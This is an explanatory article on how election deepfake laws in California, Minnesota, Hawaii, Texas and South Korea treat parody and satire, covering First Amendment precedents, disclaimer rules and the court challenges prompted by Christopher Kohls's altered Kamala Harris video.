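# Parody exemptions in deepfake law and synthetic likenesses in broadcasting

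## Deepfakes, parody and consent: the background

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered by artificial intelligence (AI), that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A synthetic likeness is a computer-made copy of a real person's face, body or voice, made with or without their consent. The two usually overlap, but a synthetic likeness too crude or cartoonish to fool anyone is not a deepfake.

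Criminals use deepfakes to steal money, and others use them to humiliate people or mislead voters. Comedians use them too, since a cloned voice is a cheap way to mock a politician, and broadcasters now use computer-made versions of real people for entertainment. Anyone drafting a law against deepfakes therefore has to decide how to treat comedy. One common answer is a parody exemption, a clause that excludes parody or satire from the law, with or without conditions.

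American deepfake legislation began in 2019, when Texas passed a law against deepfake videos close to elections and Virginia passed one on fake intimate images, according to the National Law Review's *Deepfakes-as-a-Service Meets State Laws* (2026). By January 2026, 28 states had laws on political deepfakes and 46 had laws on sexually explicit ones, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

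Definitions of a deepfake vary, which matters when liability depends on them. Ballotpedia's requires realism but no particular person, so a convincing fake of a ballot-counting room would qualify. California's lawyers, defending a 2024 election law known as AB 2839, used the term for any media in which someone's likeness is "digitally created or swapped with another person's", whether or not the result looks real. The law itself banned "materially deceptive content", which the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) describes as digital content that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". That wording is a version of the reasonable-viewer test, under which the question is whether an ordinary person would take the content for a record of real speech or conduct. How the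 clip was made matters little under such a test compared with how it looks and sounds to someone who comes across it.

### Parody and satire

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political humour under the name "Mr. Reagan", published "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", the video that prompted California's AB 2839. It showed Harris, then vice president and a presidential candidate, in her own campaign advertisement, with the audio altered so that her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it the same day on X, where his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and he signed AB 2839 in September.

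Kohls called the video a parody, and in the strict sense it was one. The standard legal definition comes from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), a US Supreme Court copyright case about a rap version of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". Justice David Souter wrote for the Court that parody "needs to mimic an original to make its point", while satire, which attacks vices and follies through ridicule, "can stand on its own two feet". A satirist may still imitate somebody, but has to justify the borrowing on other grounds. Kohls imitated Harris's advertisement and voice to ridicule Harris herself. Had he used the same cloned voice to make fun of airlines, the video would have been satire, and it would have been fair to ask why he chose her voice.

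*Campbell* concerned songs, so its distinction between parody and satire applies to faces and voices only by analogy. Drafters of election laws have also mostly ignored the distinction. AB 2839, for example, exempted "satire or parody". The distinction matters more in deciding whether a performer or producer needed permission to use someone's likeness.

The Court also declined to judge the quality of the joke, asking only whether a listener could reasonably perceive a parodic character in it. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, warned courts against letting people rationalise any commercial take-off as parody after the fact. Both points bear on deepfakes, where someone caught making a deceptive clip has a strong incentive to claim it was a joke.

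The *Campbell* question is whether parody can reasonably be perceived, while the reasonable-viewer test is whether a clip would appear authentic to a reasonable viewer. The answer to both can be yes for the same clip. When a candidate seems to call herself a diversity hire, one sensible person may recognise mockery, while another, half listening, may notice only the familiar voice and campaign footage and think the clip is real.

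### Consent and realism

It helps to sort synthetic likenesses by whether the person shown consented and whether an ordinary viewer could mistake the result for a real recording.

| | Could pass for a real recording | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| **The person agreed** | A candidate releases a deepfake of herself giving a speech she never gave | A television presenter lends his face to a computer-animated puppet |
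| **The person did not agree** | Kohls's Harris advertisement | A computer-made clip of a prime minister wrestling a dinosaur |

The puppet and the dinosaur are invented examples, but California's legislators foresaw that candidates might make deepfakes of themselves. AB 2839 allowed candidates to publish these deepfakes if they labelled them.

A person who consents to a deepfake of themselves largely has no complaint, but a realistic clip can still mislead the audience. That is presumably why California wanted a label even on a candidate's deepfake of herself. Unrealistic deepfakes cause less legal trouble. A presenter who agreed to appear in one has no grievance, and a prime minister who did not agree may be furious, but viewers won't mistake the clip for real footage.

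Among realistic fakes made without consent, parody is the hardest case. A parodist has to bring the target to mind, and with a cloned voice, the resemblance that makes the joke work also makes it deceptive. A ban broad enough to cover every deceiver will also cover parodists like Kohls, but exempting everyone who claims to be joking gives deceivers an excuse. California's lawyers struggled with this problem. They first told the court that a voter could have concluded the Harris video was real. At a later hearing, they took no position on whether AB 2839 covered it, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

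Realism is also a matter of degree, which the table's columns don't show. In the Harris clip, the voice was convincing but the words were absurd. Whether a viewer believes the clip is real depends on which of the two they focus on, and probably on what they already thought of Harris.

Realistic fakes made with consent raise comparatively few legal problems, but they might change viewers' habits. A viewer cannot tell from the picture whether the person in it agreed. People who watch pleasant, convincing fakes week after week might stop asking whether a clip is genuine. They would then do less discounting, which means treating a realistic clip as possibly fabricated and giving it less weight. It is just as conceivable that regular exposure would teach people how good the technology is and make them warier, perhaps so wary that they begin to doubt real footage. Reasoning alone does not settle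 which of these happens. But if a harmful habit does form, much of it could come from material that the law has little reason to restrict.

### False speech and the First Amendment

In most countries, a legislature could ban deceptive fakes and debate only the details. In the United States, such a ban must satisfy the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech and protects many lies.

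The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a California water board, falsely introduced himself at a public meeting as a holder of the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made such a lie punishable by up to a year in prison. The US Supreme Court struck the Act down by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, found no general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. Government may punish speech for its content only within a few historic categories, including defamation, fraud, incitement and true threats. Kennedy wrote that the usual remedy for other lies is a true reply, and many of Alvarez's neighbours had already replied to his.

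*Alvarez* protects lies less firmly than people sometimes assume, because no five justices agreed on the test. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a milder standard, intermediate scrutiny, which weighs the harm a law does to speech against the good it achieves. Breyer thought a narrower Act might survive, such as one requiring proof of specific harm. He thought a lie in a political campaign was more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting it was also more dangerous because the prosecution might itself swing the election.

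One can reasonably argue that deepfakes fall outside the spirit of the case, because Alvarez lied about himself, while someone who makes a deepfake puts words in another person's mouth and may harm that person. The argument has force, but the harms it describes mostly fall within categories that the law already recognises.

Defamation is the closest fit for deepfakes. A person can sue over a false statement of fact that damages their reputation. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", which, despite its name, means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Fraud, as Breyer summarised it, typically requires a material misrepresentation, a victim who relied on it, and actual injury. *Alvarez* does not protect frauds like the one against the engineering firm Arup. In January 2024 an Arup employee joined a video call with a fake chief financial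 officer and several fake colleagues, then authorised 15 transfers worth $25 million, the National Law Review reports.

A law that goes beyond such categories and singles out speech for what it communicates faces strict scrutiny. Judges presume the law is unconstitutional, and the government must prove that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court applied these principles to Colorado's ban on talk therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Justice Neil Gorsuch repeated that it is "rare" for a regulation to survive the test, as SCOTUSblog reported. Eight of the nine justices ruled for the therapist. In a separate opinion, Justice Kagan thought the case would have been closer if Colorado's law had not favored one viewpoint, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles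 v. Salazar (2026)* (2026). Her point also matters for election laws, because a statute that punishes fakes that hurt a candidate but ignores fakes that flatter one favors a viewpoint in much the same way.

### Parody that nobody believes

Satirists have a further protection, which came from a lawsuit over a mock Campari advertisement. *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed the parody in November 1983. In it, the minister Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously". Falwell sued, and the jury rejected his libel claim because it found that nobody could reasonably understand the page as describing actual facts about him. But it awarded him damages for emotional distress, including $100,000 in compensation.

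In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), all eight US Supreme Court justices who heard the case agreed to overturn the damages awarded to Jerry Falwell for the distress a parody had caused him. The Court held that public figures cannot recover damages for such distress unless the parody contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell had argued that the parody was too outrageous to deserve protection. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered that an "outrageousness" standard would let jurors punish whatever they disliked, and that political cartoonists had always used cruelty.

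This rule comfortably protects the dinosaur clip but may not protect the Harris clip. The Court based its ruling for the magazine in *Hustler* on the jury's finding that the Falwell page was not believable, but with a realistic deepfake, believability is in dispute. The actual-malice rule also protects parodists less than newspapers, because a reporter can make an honest mistake, while someone who fakes a speech knows that the speaker never gave it. Read literally, the rule then leaves the parodist with one main defence, that the clip does not state a fact. That again depends on whether a reasonable viewer would believe the clip, and under AB 2839 a finding that they would was a step towards liability.

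*Hustler* also contains a passage that defenders of deepfake laws can cite. Rehnquist wrote that counterspeech, however persuasive, cannot easily repair the damage a falsehood does to someone's reputation. In *Alvarez*, Kennedy was far more confident that true speech can counter false speech. He reconciled the two positions by reading such earlier remarks as being about defamation and similar injuries, not lies in general. When a deepfake both humiliates a candidate and misleads voters, defenders and opponents of these laws can each find support in Supreme Court opinions.

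### Labels as compelled speech

Labelling seems like an obvious compromise because it lets satirists publish as long as they say that the clip is fake. Lawyers call this kind of provision a safe harbour. A labelled safe harbour protects the speaker from liability only if the content carries a prescribed disclaimer.

But the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), anti-abortion pregnancy centres challenged a California law that required licensed clinics to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to post a notice at the entrance, in at least 48-point type, saying that they had no licence. The US Supreme Court sided with the centres by five votes to four. A compelled notice changes the content of what a person says, so courts usually treat it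 with the same suspicion as other content-based laws. The Court has been more lenient when a business must disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its own services, but even then the requirement must not be unduly burdensome.

A political joke is not usually an advertisement, so the lenient rule is hard to invoke. A required label can also be more of a burden than it sounds. AB 2839 required the disclaimer to run for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text on screen, and in Kohls's case it would have filled the frame. The Supreme Court had already remarked in a footnote to *Campbell*, a copyright case, that "Parody serves its goals whether labeled or not", and saw no reason to make parodists state the obvious. But the case for a label is strongest when a deepfake is so convincing that the joke may not be obvious.

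## How election deepfake laws treat satire

Requiring a label is only one way to exempt satire from an election deepfake law. Whether satirists need special protection depends on how the rest of the law is written.

### What a drafter has to decide

A satirical clip needs an exemption only if it meets the law's definition of a deepfake. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) compared the laws of 18 states and found that 13 covered only media that a reasonable person would believe. Those laws allow an obviously absurd fake even without an exemption for satire. Wisconsin's law has no such requirement. It covers audio and video made substantially with generative AI and intended to influence voting, so a clip that fools nobody may still need a label. The Texas law covers only videos, and only those "created with the intent to deceive".

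Many of these laws also apply only near an election, when the victim has little time to reply. The usual window is 90 days, according to *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, an update from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Texas chose 30 days, and California's AB 2839 originally set 120. Hawaii's window ran from the first working day of February in every even-numbered year to the general election, which would have been nine months in 2026.

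The laws also differ in the state of mind they require of the speaker. AB 2839 used the actual malice standard from defamation law. Minnesota requires much the same, plus an intent to injure a candidate or influence the election result. These requirements protect people who share a fake in good faith, but they do little for satirists, who know their own clips are fake and often want the candidate to lose votes. Texas's requirement of an intent to deceive is much better at distinguishing satire from deception.

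Comedians' legal risk depends a good deal on who may sue. AB 2839 originally gave that right to any "recipient", meaning anyone who saw or heard the clip, so a comedian with a million viewers could be sued by any of them. The court also had to award the winner's legal fees. New Hampshire lets only the candidate or election official shown in the fake seek a court order against it, Larkin found. In Maryland, only the state can enforce the law, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

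Penalties vary just as widely. Utah's courts can impose up to $1,000 per violation and Oregon's up to $10,000, while Minnesota can send people to jail.

Most legislatures exempt certain speakers, usually news organisations that show a fake to report on it. AB 2839 exempted newscasts, documentaries and "commentary of general interest", provided the station made clear that the content was not authentic. To qualify, a satirical programme would have to argue that it counted as commentary and tell viewers that the clip was fake.

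### California's unconditional exemption

California has two laws against deceptive election media, and they treat satire differently. The older one, section 20010 of the state's Elections Code, dates from 2019. It applies for 60 days before an election, and only a candidate who appears in the clip may sue. Its parody exemption, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026), covers any "materially deceptive audio or visual media that constitutes satire or parody", without requiring a label or setting any other condition. In September 2026 legislators extended the section until January 2031.

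The exemption matters only for convincing clips, since section 20010 already excludes anything a reasonable person would not take for authentic. A satirical deepfake can therefore fool its audience and still be legal. This is generous to satirists, but it also gives people who want to deceive a reason to present their clips as satire.

Labeling a clip "parody" isn't enough to exempt it, because the clip has to *be* satire or parody. The section defines neither word and leaves open whether a court should consider the maker's intention, the clip's content or how viewers understood it. The candidate must prove a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, so the candidate would probably lose if it were unclear whether the clip was satire or parody.

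### California's labelled safe harbour

AB 2839 initially took the same approach. The bill was proposed in February 2024, five months before Kohls posted his Harris video, and an April summary, the California State Assembly's *AB 2839* (2024), listed satire and parody among the exemptions without requiring a label. Legislators added a condition before Newsom signed the bill in September. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California AB 2839 (Election Advertisements)* (2024), protected satire only if it carried the sentence "This ____ has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with "image", "audio" or "video" in the blank.

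AB 2839 required the label to be read aloud in audio clips at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if the clip was longer than two minutes. It also prohibited removing the label or knowingly reposting the clip without it, and treated either act as evidence of intent to distribute deceptive content.

This safe harbour protected convincing fakes only if they were labelled, whatever their merit as satire. Unconvincing fakes needed no label because they fell outside the definition, so the labelling requirement narrowed the exemption in the cases where a satirist would want it.

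A federal judge barred California from enforcing this version against Kohls and the other plaintiffs. Legislators then rewrote it in AB 502, which passed the Assembly by 61 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026). Newsom approved it on 19 September 2026, in time for that November's election. The new text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, shortens the window for fakes of candidates to 30 days and removes the right of any recipient to sue. Satire is now exempt if it carries the label *or* if "a reasonable person would understand that the content was satire or parody".

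The law covers only content that would appear authentic to a reasonable person. A clip like the Harris video can meet that test and also qualify for the second route, if the first test concerns how the clip looks and sounds and the second concerns what it means. If a judge merged the tests, the new exemption would have almost no effect.

### How much of the screen the label fills

The 2024 rule that the label be as large as the largest other text in the video caused particular trouble. In his October 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez, who sits on the federal district court in eastern California, wrote that the label would fill the screen in Kohls's case and in "many other cases". Whether he was right about the other cases depends on the size of the largest text in each video.

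A vertical phone video usually measures 1,080 by 1,920 pixels. In Arial, a common typeface, the sentence "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." is about 29 times as long as the type size. With normal line spacing of 1.2 times the type size, the share of the screen it needs is roughly:

share = (29 × 1.2 × type size²) ÷ (1,080 × 1,920)

The label's area grows with the square of the type size, so doubling the type size of the largest caption quadruples the area the label covers. The actual area is slightly larger than the formula predicts, because words do not break neatly at the edge of the screen.

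| Largest text in the video | Lines the label needs | Share of screen height |
|---|---|---|
| 60 pixels (an ordinary caption) | 2 | 7.5% |
| 120 pixels (a bold headline) | 4 | 30% |
| 180 pixels (a giant slogan) | 6 | 68% |

In type larger than about 198 pixels, the word "manipulated" is wider than the screen, so the maker would have to split it. A parody of a campaign advertisement may well need a slogan of that size, since the word "VOTE" in 200-pixel capitals takes up only half the width of a phone video.

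The judge's objection holds for videos with very large lettering, but in a comedian's video with only ordinary captions, the warning would have covered less than a tenth of the screen. The rule was still badly designed because it tied the warning's size to the size of the lettering, an unrelated artistic choice. AB 502 sets a fixed minimum of 4% of the video's shorter side. On a phone video that is 43 pixels, and the label fills about 5% of the screen's height.

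### Minnesota's reliance on the reasonable viewer

Minnesota has no parody exemption. Section 609.771 of its statutes, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, applies to a recording or image "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or conduct" that never happened. The law does not cover satire that is less realistic than this, and it gives other satire no special treatment.

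The definition also requires that production of the fake depend substantially on technical means "rather than the ability of another individual" to impersonate the person shown. It therefore does not cover an impressionist's act, however convincing, but it can cover a comedian who gets the same result from a voice-cloning program.

Spreading such a fake is a crime if the person shown did not consent, the sender knew or recklessly disregarded that it was fake, and the sender meant to injure a candidate or influence an election. The maximum penalty for a first offence is normally 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, rising to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine for a repeat offence within five years. A candidate for state or local office who is convicted forfeits the nomination or the office.

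Larkin described the window as the 90 days before an election, but the law's current text is narrower. It covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting starts, which happens 46 days before a primary or general election in Minnesota.

A parody label gives no automatic protection in Minnesota, but it may still help a defendant. If the word "parody" fills half the picture, a reasonable person might not believe what the clip shows. A label in the caption beneath the video is a weaker defence, because a prosecutor could argue that it does not make the recording itself any less realistic.

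### Hawaii's general disclaimer

Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024, by contrast, did not mention satire. It offered everyone, including satirists, the same safe harbour if they added a disclaimer that the media "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows something that did not occur. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the Act in January 2026 in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), which quotes the main provisions.

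As in California, the label's letters had to be at least as large as the largest other text, but the required message was longer, so it would have filled more of the screen. Anyone who made a fake from existing footage also had to cite the original. That requirement suits documentaries better than comedy, since a comedian would have to interrupt the joke to give a reference.

Act 191 applied only to "advertisements", but the term covered almost any communication for or against a candidate, apart from small items such as bumper stickers. Distributors broke the law only if they recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour. The person shown and organisations representing voters likely to be deceived could also sue for damages.

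Broadcasters, cable operators and satellite providers were exempt unless they had helped to make the fake. This protected a station that carried somebody else's advertisement, but a comedy programme that made its own deepfakes still needed the disclaimer.

### One clip under all four designs

Suppose a comedian who wants a candidate for governor to lose makes a realistic AI clip in which she confides that she decides how to vote by reading her horoscope. He posts it 40 days before a November election in an even-numbered year, with "parody" in small letters at the bottom. A stranger crops out the word and reposts the clip as a leaked recording, knowing it is fake.

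The table shows how each law, as enacted, applies if a reasonable viewer would believe the clip and could easily miss the small label. It uses the 2024 version of AB 2839. Day 40 falls within all four windows, though by only six days in Minnesota.

| Law | Comedian's post, labelled "parody" | Stranger's repost, no label | What would protect the comedian |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 20010 | Legal if a court accepts it as satire | Arguably legal | Being satire or parody |
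| California, AB 2839 (2024) | Illegal, because the label has the wrong wording and size | Illegal | The exact sentence, as large as the largest text |
| Minnesota, section 609.771 | A crime | A crime | A clip that no reasonable person would believe |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Illegal, because "parody" does not tell viewers that the speech never occurred | Illegal | A full disclaimer and a citation of any original footage |

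The comedian does badly under three of the four laws, which put him in the same position as the stranger even though he honestly labeled his clip with a word most people would understand. A more prominent label might protect him by taking the clip outside the definition of a deceptive fake, but he would have to guess how prominent it had to be.

Section 20010 has the opposite weakness. Its exemption depends on what the clip is rather than how somebody presents it, so the stranger can argue that the recording was satire when the comedian made it and still is. A court might answer that the same footage stops being satire once somebody passes it off as a leak, and the wording supports either view.

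Under California's 2026 rewrite, neither post would break the law, because day 40 is outside the new 30-day window. If both men had posted on day 20 instead, the stranger would probably be liable. The comedian's liability would depend on whether a reasonable person would get the joke, which seems the right test in his case.

The stranger in this example is also unusually easy to blame. Label loss, the disappearance of a disclaimer when someone cuts, copies or reposts a clip, can happen without malice. Someone may record part of a video on a phone, and thousands of people may then share the copy because they believe it. These laws generally require knowledge or recklessness, which those people lack, so they rarely apply to the people who do most of the sharing.

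This interpretation is based on the text of the laws, and prosecutors have brought few cases in which judges could test it. Larkin found no apparent prosecutions for manipulated media during the 2024 elections and called the laws "largely symbolic".

### How many states have such laws

Ballotpedia counted 28 states with laws on political deepfakes in January 2026, and MultiState counted 31 in July. Most of the difference comes from states that joined the list between the two counts. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, which the advocacy group last updated on 21 October 2026, shows five states joining in 2026: Vermont, Maine and Tennessee in March, Maryland in May and Louisiana in June.

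But adding five to 28 gives 33, so the counters must also disagree about what qualifies. The tracker's entries total 32 states with Hawaii and 31 without it. Both totals exclude Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* announced Maryland as the 30th state in May, which matches the tracker only if Hawaii is left out. MultiState, by contrast, includes laws that courts have blocked, so its 31 states may differ from the tracker's 31.

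General laws also complicate the count. WashU Law's *Political Media*, a table of statutes, includes New Jersey's criminal deepfake law, which is not specific to elections. Public Citizen leaves it out. That law may explain why Ballotpedia's January figure was one higher than the tracker's entries for the same date. A fair summary is that slightly more than 30 states have legislated and a few of the laws are no longer fully enforceable.

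Most of these states allow deceptive political deepfakes that carry a disclaimer. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as prohibiting them even with one. WashU Law describes Minnesota's law the same way, and the Wiley Rein alert lists Maryland and Texas. Oregon's place on the list is doubtful because Larkin compared 18 states, including Oregon, and found that only Minnesota and Texas had no disclosure rule. But Ballotpedia counted three bans without a disclosure exception in January, before Maryland's law existed, which fits MultiState's list better than Larkin's finding.

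Maryland's law took effect on 1 June 2026 and requires the state's elections administrator to act on credible reports of election misinformation, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. The Texas ban leaves some room for satire. Under Texas law, a video is a deepfake only if its maker intended to deceive, and a clear label is good evidence that the maker did not.

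### South Korea's national ban

South Korea has a stricter, nationwide rule. In December 2023 its National Assembly added Article 82-8 to the Public Official Election Act. For the 90 days before an election, nobody may make, edit, distribute, show or post AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning if they are hard to distinguish from reality. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. Before that period, campaigners may use such material if they label it.

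As enacted, the article has no exemption for parody, and a label is no defence during the 90 days before a vote. The article also applies to candidates who make deepfakes of themselves, which California allows with a disclaimer. A satirist could argue that the clip is too obviously unreal to be mistaken for a recording, which is close to Minnesota's test, or that it was comedy or commentary and not campaigning. The second argument could protect a comedian who mocks every candidate equally, but it would be hard for the maker of the horoscope clip to use, because he wanted his target to lose. If he posted the clip in Seoul 40 days before a vote, he would probably be breaking the law even with a prominent label.

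## How parody exemptions have fared in court

Since 2024, federal judges have ruled on election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana. The laws' opponents won in every state except Minnesota, where judges have so far refused to block the law, partly because they decided it does not cover labeled satire. The California and Minnesota cases both began with Kohls's video of Kamala Harris.

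### The Harris clip and its reposts

Kohls posted his fake advertisement on YouTube five days after Joe Biden dropped out of the presidential race. In it, a cloned voice introduces Harris as the Democratic candidate "because Joe Biden finally exposed his senility at the debate", according to MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*. The voice also calls her a "deep state puppet" and says anyone who criticises her is both sexist and racist.

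Kohls put "PARODY" in the video's title and included a disclaimer that the sounds or visuals were "significantly edited or digitally generated". Musk then shared the video on X without saying that it was a parody or AI-generated. Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, shared Musk's post, also without saying so. Chief Judge Steven Colloton set out these facts in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), an opinion for the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota.

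The video lost its parody label without any cropping or editing, because the word "parody" was in the title and not in the picture. X users reposted the video more than 240,000 times.

Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota complained that the video broke X's rule against deceptive media. On 17 September 2024 Newsom announced that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal in the state of California", according to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues, 2026). Kohls sued within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the non-profit law firm that represents him. Ten days later he and Franson sued Minnesota too.

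### AB 2839 and the joke

California's lawyers first argued that AB 2839 did not threaten satirists, because it covered only media that looked like an authentic record and satire is not presented as one. Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in August 2025. He found that ordinary people had mistaken videos by Kohls and by another plaintiff, the satirical news site the Babylon Bee, for real ones. He also noted that the law could apply to a clip that looked authentic even if it fooled nobody.

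Both sides accepted that a law restricting political speech by its content had to pass strict scrutiny. Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint as well, because it punished only fakes that were likely to hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in a result. He also refused to treat the law as a modern form of defamation or fraud, because it required only that harm be "reasonably likely", without proof that any had occurred.

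Mendez did accept that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. Legislators had pointed to robocalls that used a fake Biden voice to tell people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But he thought narrower laws could deal with such cases. California could ban demonstrable lies about when, where and how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates voters. It could also let only the injured candidate sue. A ban on lies about voting procedure might well cover the fake Biden calls but would not cover the Harris clip.

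The state had a better argument about the label. Campaign laws have long required political advertisers to disclose who paid for an advertisement, and judges review those rules more leniently than other restrictions on speech. California's lawyers argued that a notice of manipulation was a similar disclosure. Mendez answered that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," because satire is creative work and any words the state makes satirists add will change it.

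The scope of that sentence is unclear. On a narrow reading, the only problem with California's label was its size. Mendez had found that it would fill the screen in many videos, and he cited a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Hawaii, rejected a San Francisco health warning that took up 20% of an advertisement. A label in ordinary caption type would take up much less space than that and might be upheld. On a broad reading, the state cannot require comedians to label their jokes at all.

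Mendez could have chosen between these readings when California asked him to delete the type-size rule and keep the rest of the safe harbour. He refused, because the remaining rule would have required labels on satire but not on deceptive media that was not meant to be funny. AB 2839 as enacted banned most other deceptive media outright, so his objection makes sense only if that ban has already been struck down and the labelling rule stands alone. The objection also suggests that he might have viewed a law requiring labels on all realistic election fakes more favourably.

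Mendez cited no evidence about how audiences react to labels, and the Harris clip is an awkward example for his argument because people found it funny enough to share even with "PARODY" in its title. The Babylon Bee argued more carefully in its complaint that the required label would make its satire so obvious that there would be no point in posting it. Such a label would do real harm to deadpan satire, which works by letting readers believe something for a moment before they notice that it is absurd. It would do much less harm to Kohls's video, in which the fake Harris gives the joke away almost as soon as she speaks. Drafters face a difficulty because deadpan satire, the kind that labels damage most, is also the kind most likely to fool people.

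Mendez also considered the law too vague, because people cannot reliably predict whether a fake will hurt a candidate. He gave the example of a satirical clip in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please the candidate's supporters and put off everyone else, so whether it was illegal would depend on who watched it.

His order protected only the plaintiffs Kohls, the Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert, so other Californians remained subject to the 2024 version of the law.

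### AB 2655 and the platforms

Newsom had signed a companion law, AB 2655, which applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. It required them to remove some deceptive election media within 72 hours of a report, label other items, and respond to every report within 36 hours. Such a law can hurt satirists even if it never mentions them, because a platform that is unsure about a clip has good reason to remove it.

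Mendez struck down AB 2655 in the same month as AB 2839, but on different grounds. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents states from treating an online platform as the publisher of its users' posts. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that the state law conflicted with Section 230 when applied to X and the video platform Rumble. The order bars California from enforcing AB 2655 against those companies and leaves their First Amendment claims undecided. Kurtzberg and colleagues report that California later agreed not to enforce the law against any other service that Section 230 protects.

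After the ruling, California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and a spokesperson for Newsom, quoted by The Washington Stand, defended "commonsense labeling requirements" for deepfakes. The state mainly argues that a platform has no editorial choice about a fake the law requires it to remove, so the law does not treat the platform as a publisher. X replies that deciding what to remove is what publishers do, and that AB 2655 would have let the state make that decision for them.

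X also points out that its staff would still have to judge which clips looked authentic. That judgment can be difficult. Even the state's lawyers would not say whether the Harris video met the nearly identical definition in AB 2839, and a content moderator with 36 hours to respond would probably do no better.

The appeal concerns AB 2655, so it will not directly decide whether California may require labels on satire. Some of the other parties have also asked the Ninth Circuit to consider the First Amendment, which could lead to a broader ruling. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page listed no decision as of August 2026.

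### Hawaii's general disclaimer in court

Hawaii's Act 191 was roughly the law that Mendez seemed to prefer, since its disclaimer did not single out satire. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii still struck the act down on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to take effect again for that year's elections.

The Babylon Bee was again a plaintiff, along with Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics and religion to several thousand followers. She wanted to share AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". Hawaii's lawyers argued that no reasonable viewer could believe self-described satire. Judge Shanlyn Park disagreed, noting that readers had mistaken the Babylon Bee's stories for real news and that O'Brien's images looked remarkably like Green. The state also never promised not to prosecute either plaintiff.

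Park applied strict scrutiny because the Act regulated speech about elections based on its content and treated some speakers better than others. A broadcaster could carry a fake made by somebody else without adding a disclaimer, while O'Brien could not post the same fake without one. The exemption had a practical purpose, but it made the law harder to defend.

Hawaii had tried to avoid viewpoint discrimination by covering fakes that help candidates as well as those that hurt them. Park thought this would make little difference in practice, because "nobody will sue" over a fake that wins them votes. Drafters will find that objection hard to answer, since it applies to almost any law that relies on the injured person to complain.

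Like Mendez, Park accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, although nothing showed that Hawaii's legislators had considered any example of a deepfake affecting one. Act 191 failed because the state had not shown that it needed to restrict so much speech. Hawaii already had a law against knowingly spreading false information about how to vote or about a candidate's withdrawal. The state's lawyers also conceded that much of what the Act restricted was already defamation, and they offered no evidence that existing laws were inadequate.

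The Act's breadth was a further problem. At the hearing, the state's lawyer agreed that it covered private messages, even those that only one person saw. It also covered media made with "digital technology", a term it did not define, so it could apply to a minor photo edit.

Park quoted Mendez's line about killing the joke and agreed that a compelled disclaimer would change the message of the plaintiffs' satire. Her reasoning on this point did not depend on the label's type size, which favours the broad reading of his ruling. Still, Hawaii had the same type-size rule as California, so neither judge has had to rule on a small label.

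### Whether a reply can come in time

Both judges thought the states should have tried counterspeech before restricting satire. Experts for California and Hawaii argued that political deepfakes spread too quickly for a correction to catch up, and described them as "sticky", meaning they stay in people's minds. If a fake appears the night before an election, many people will vote before they see a correction.

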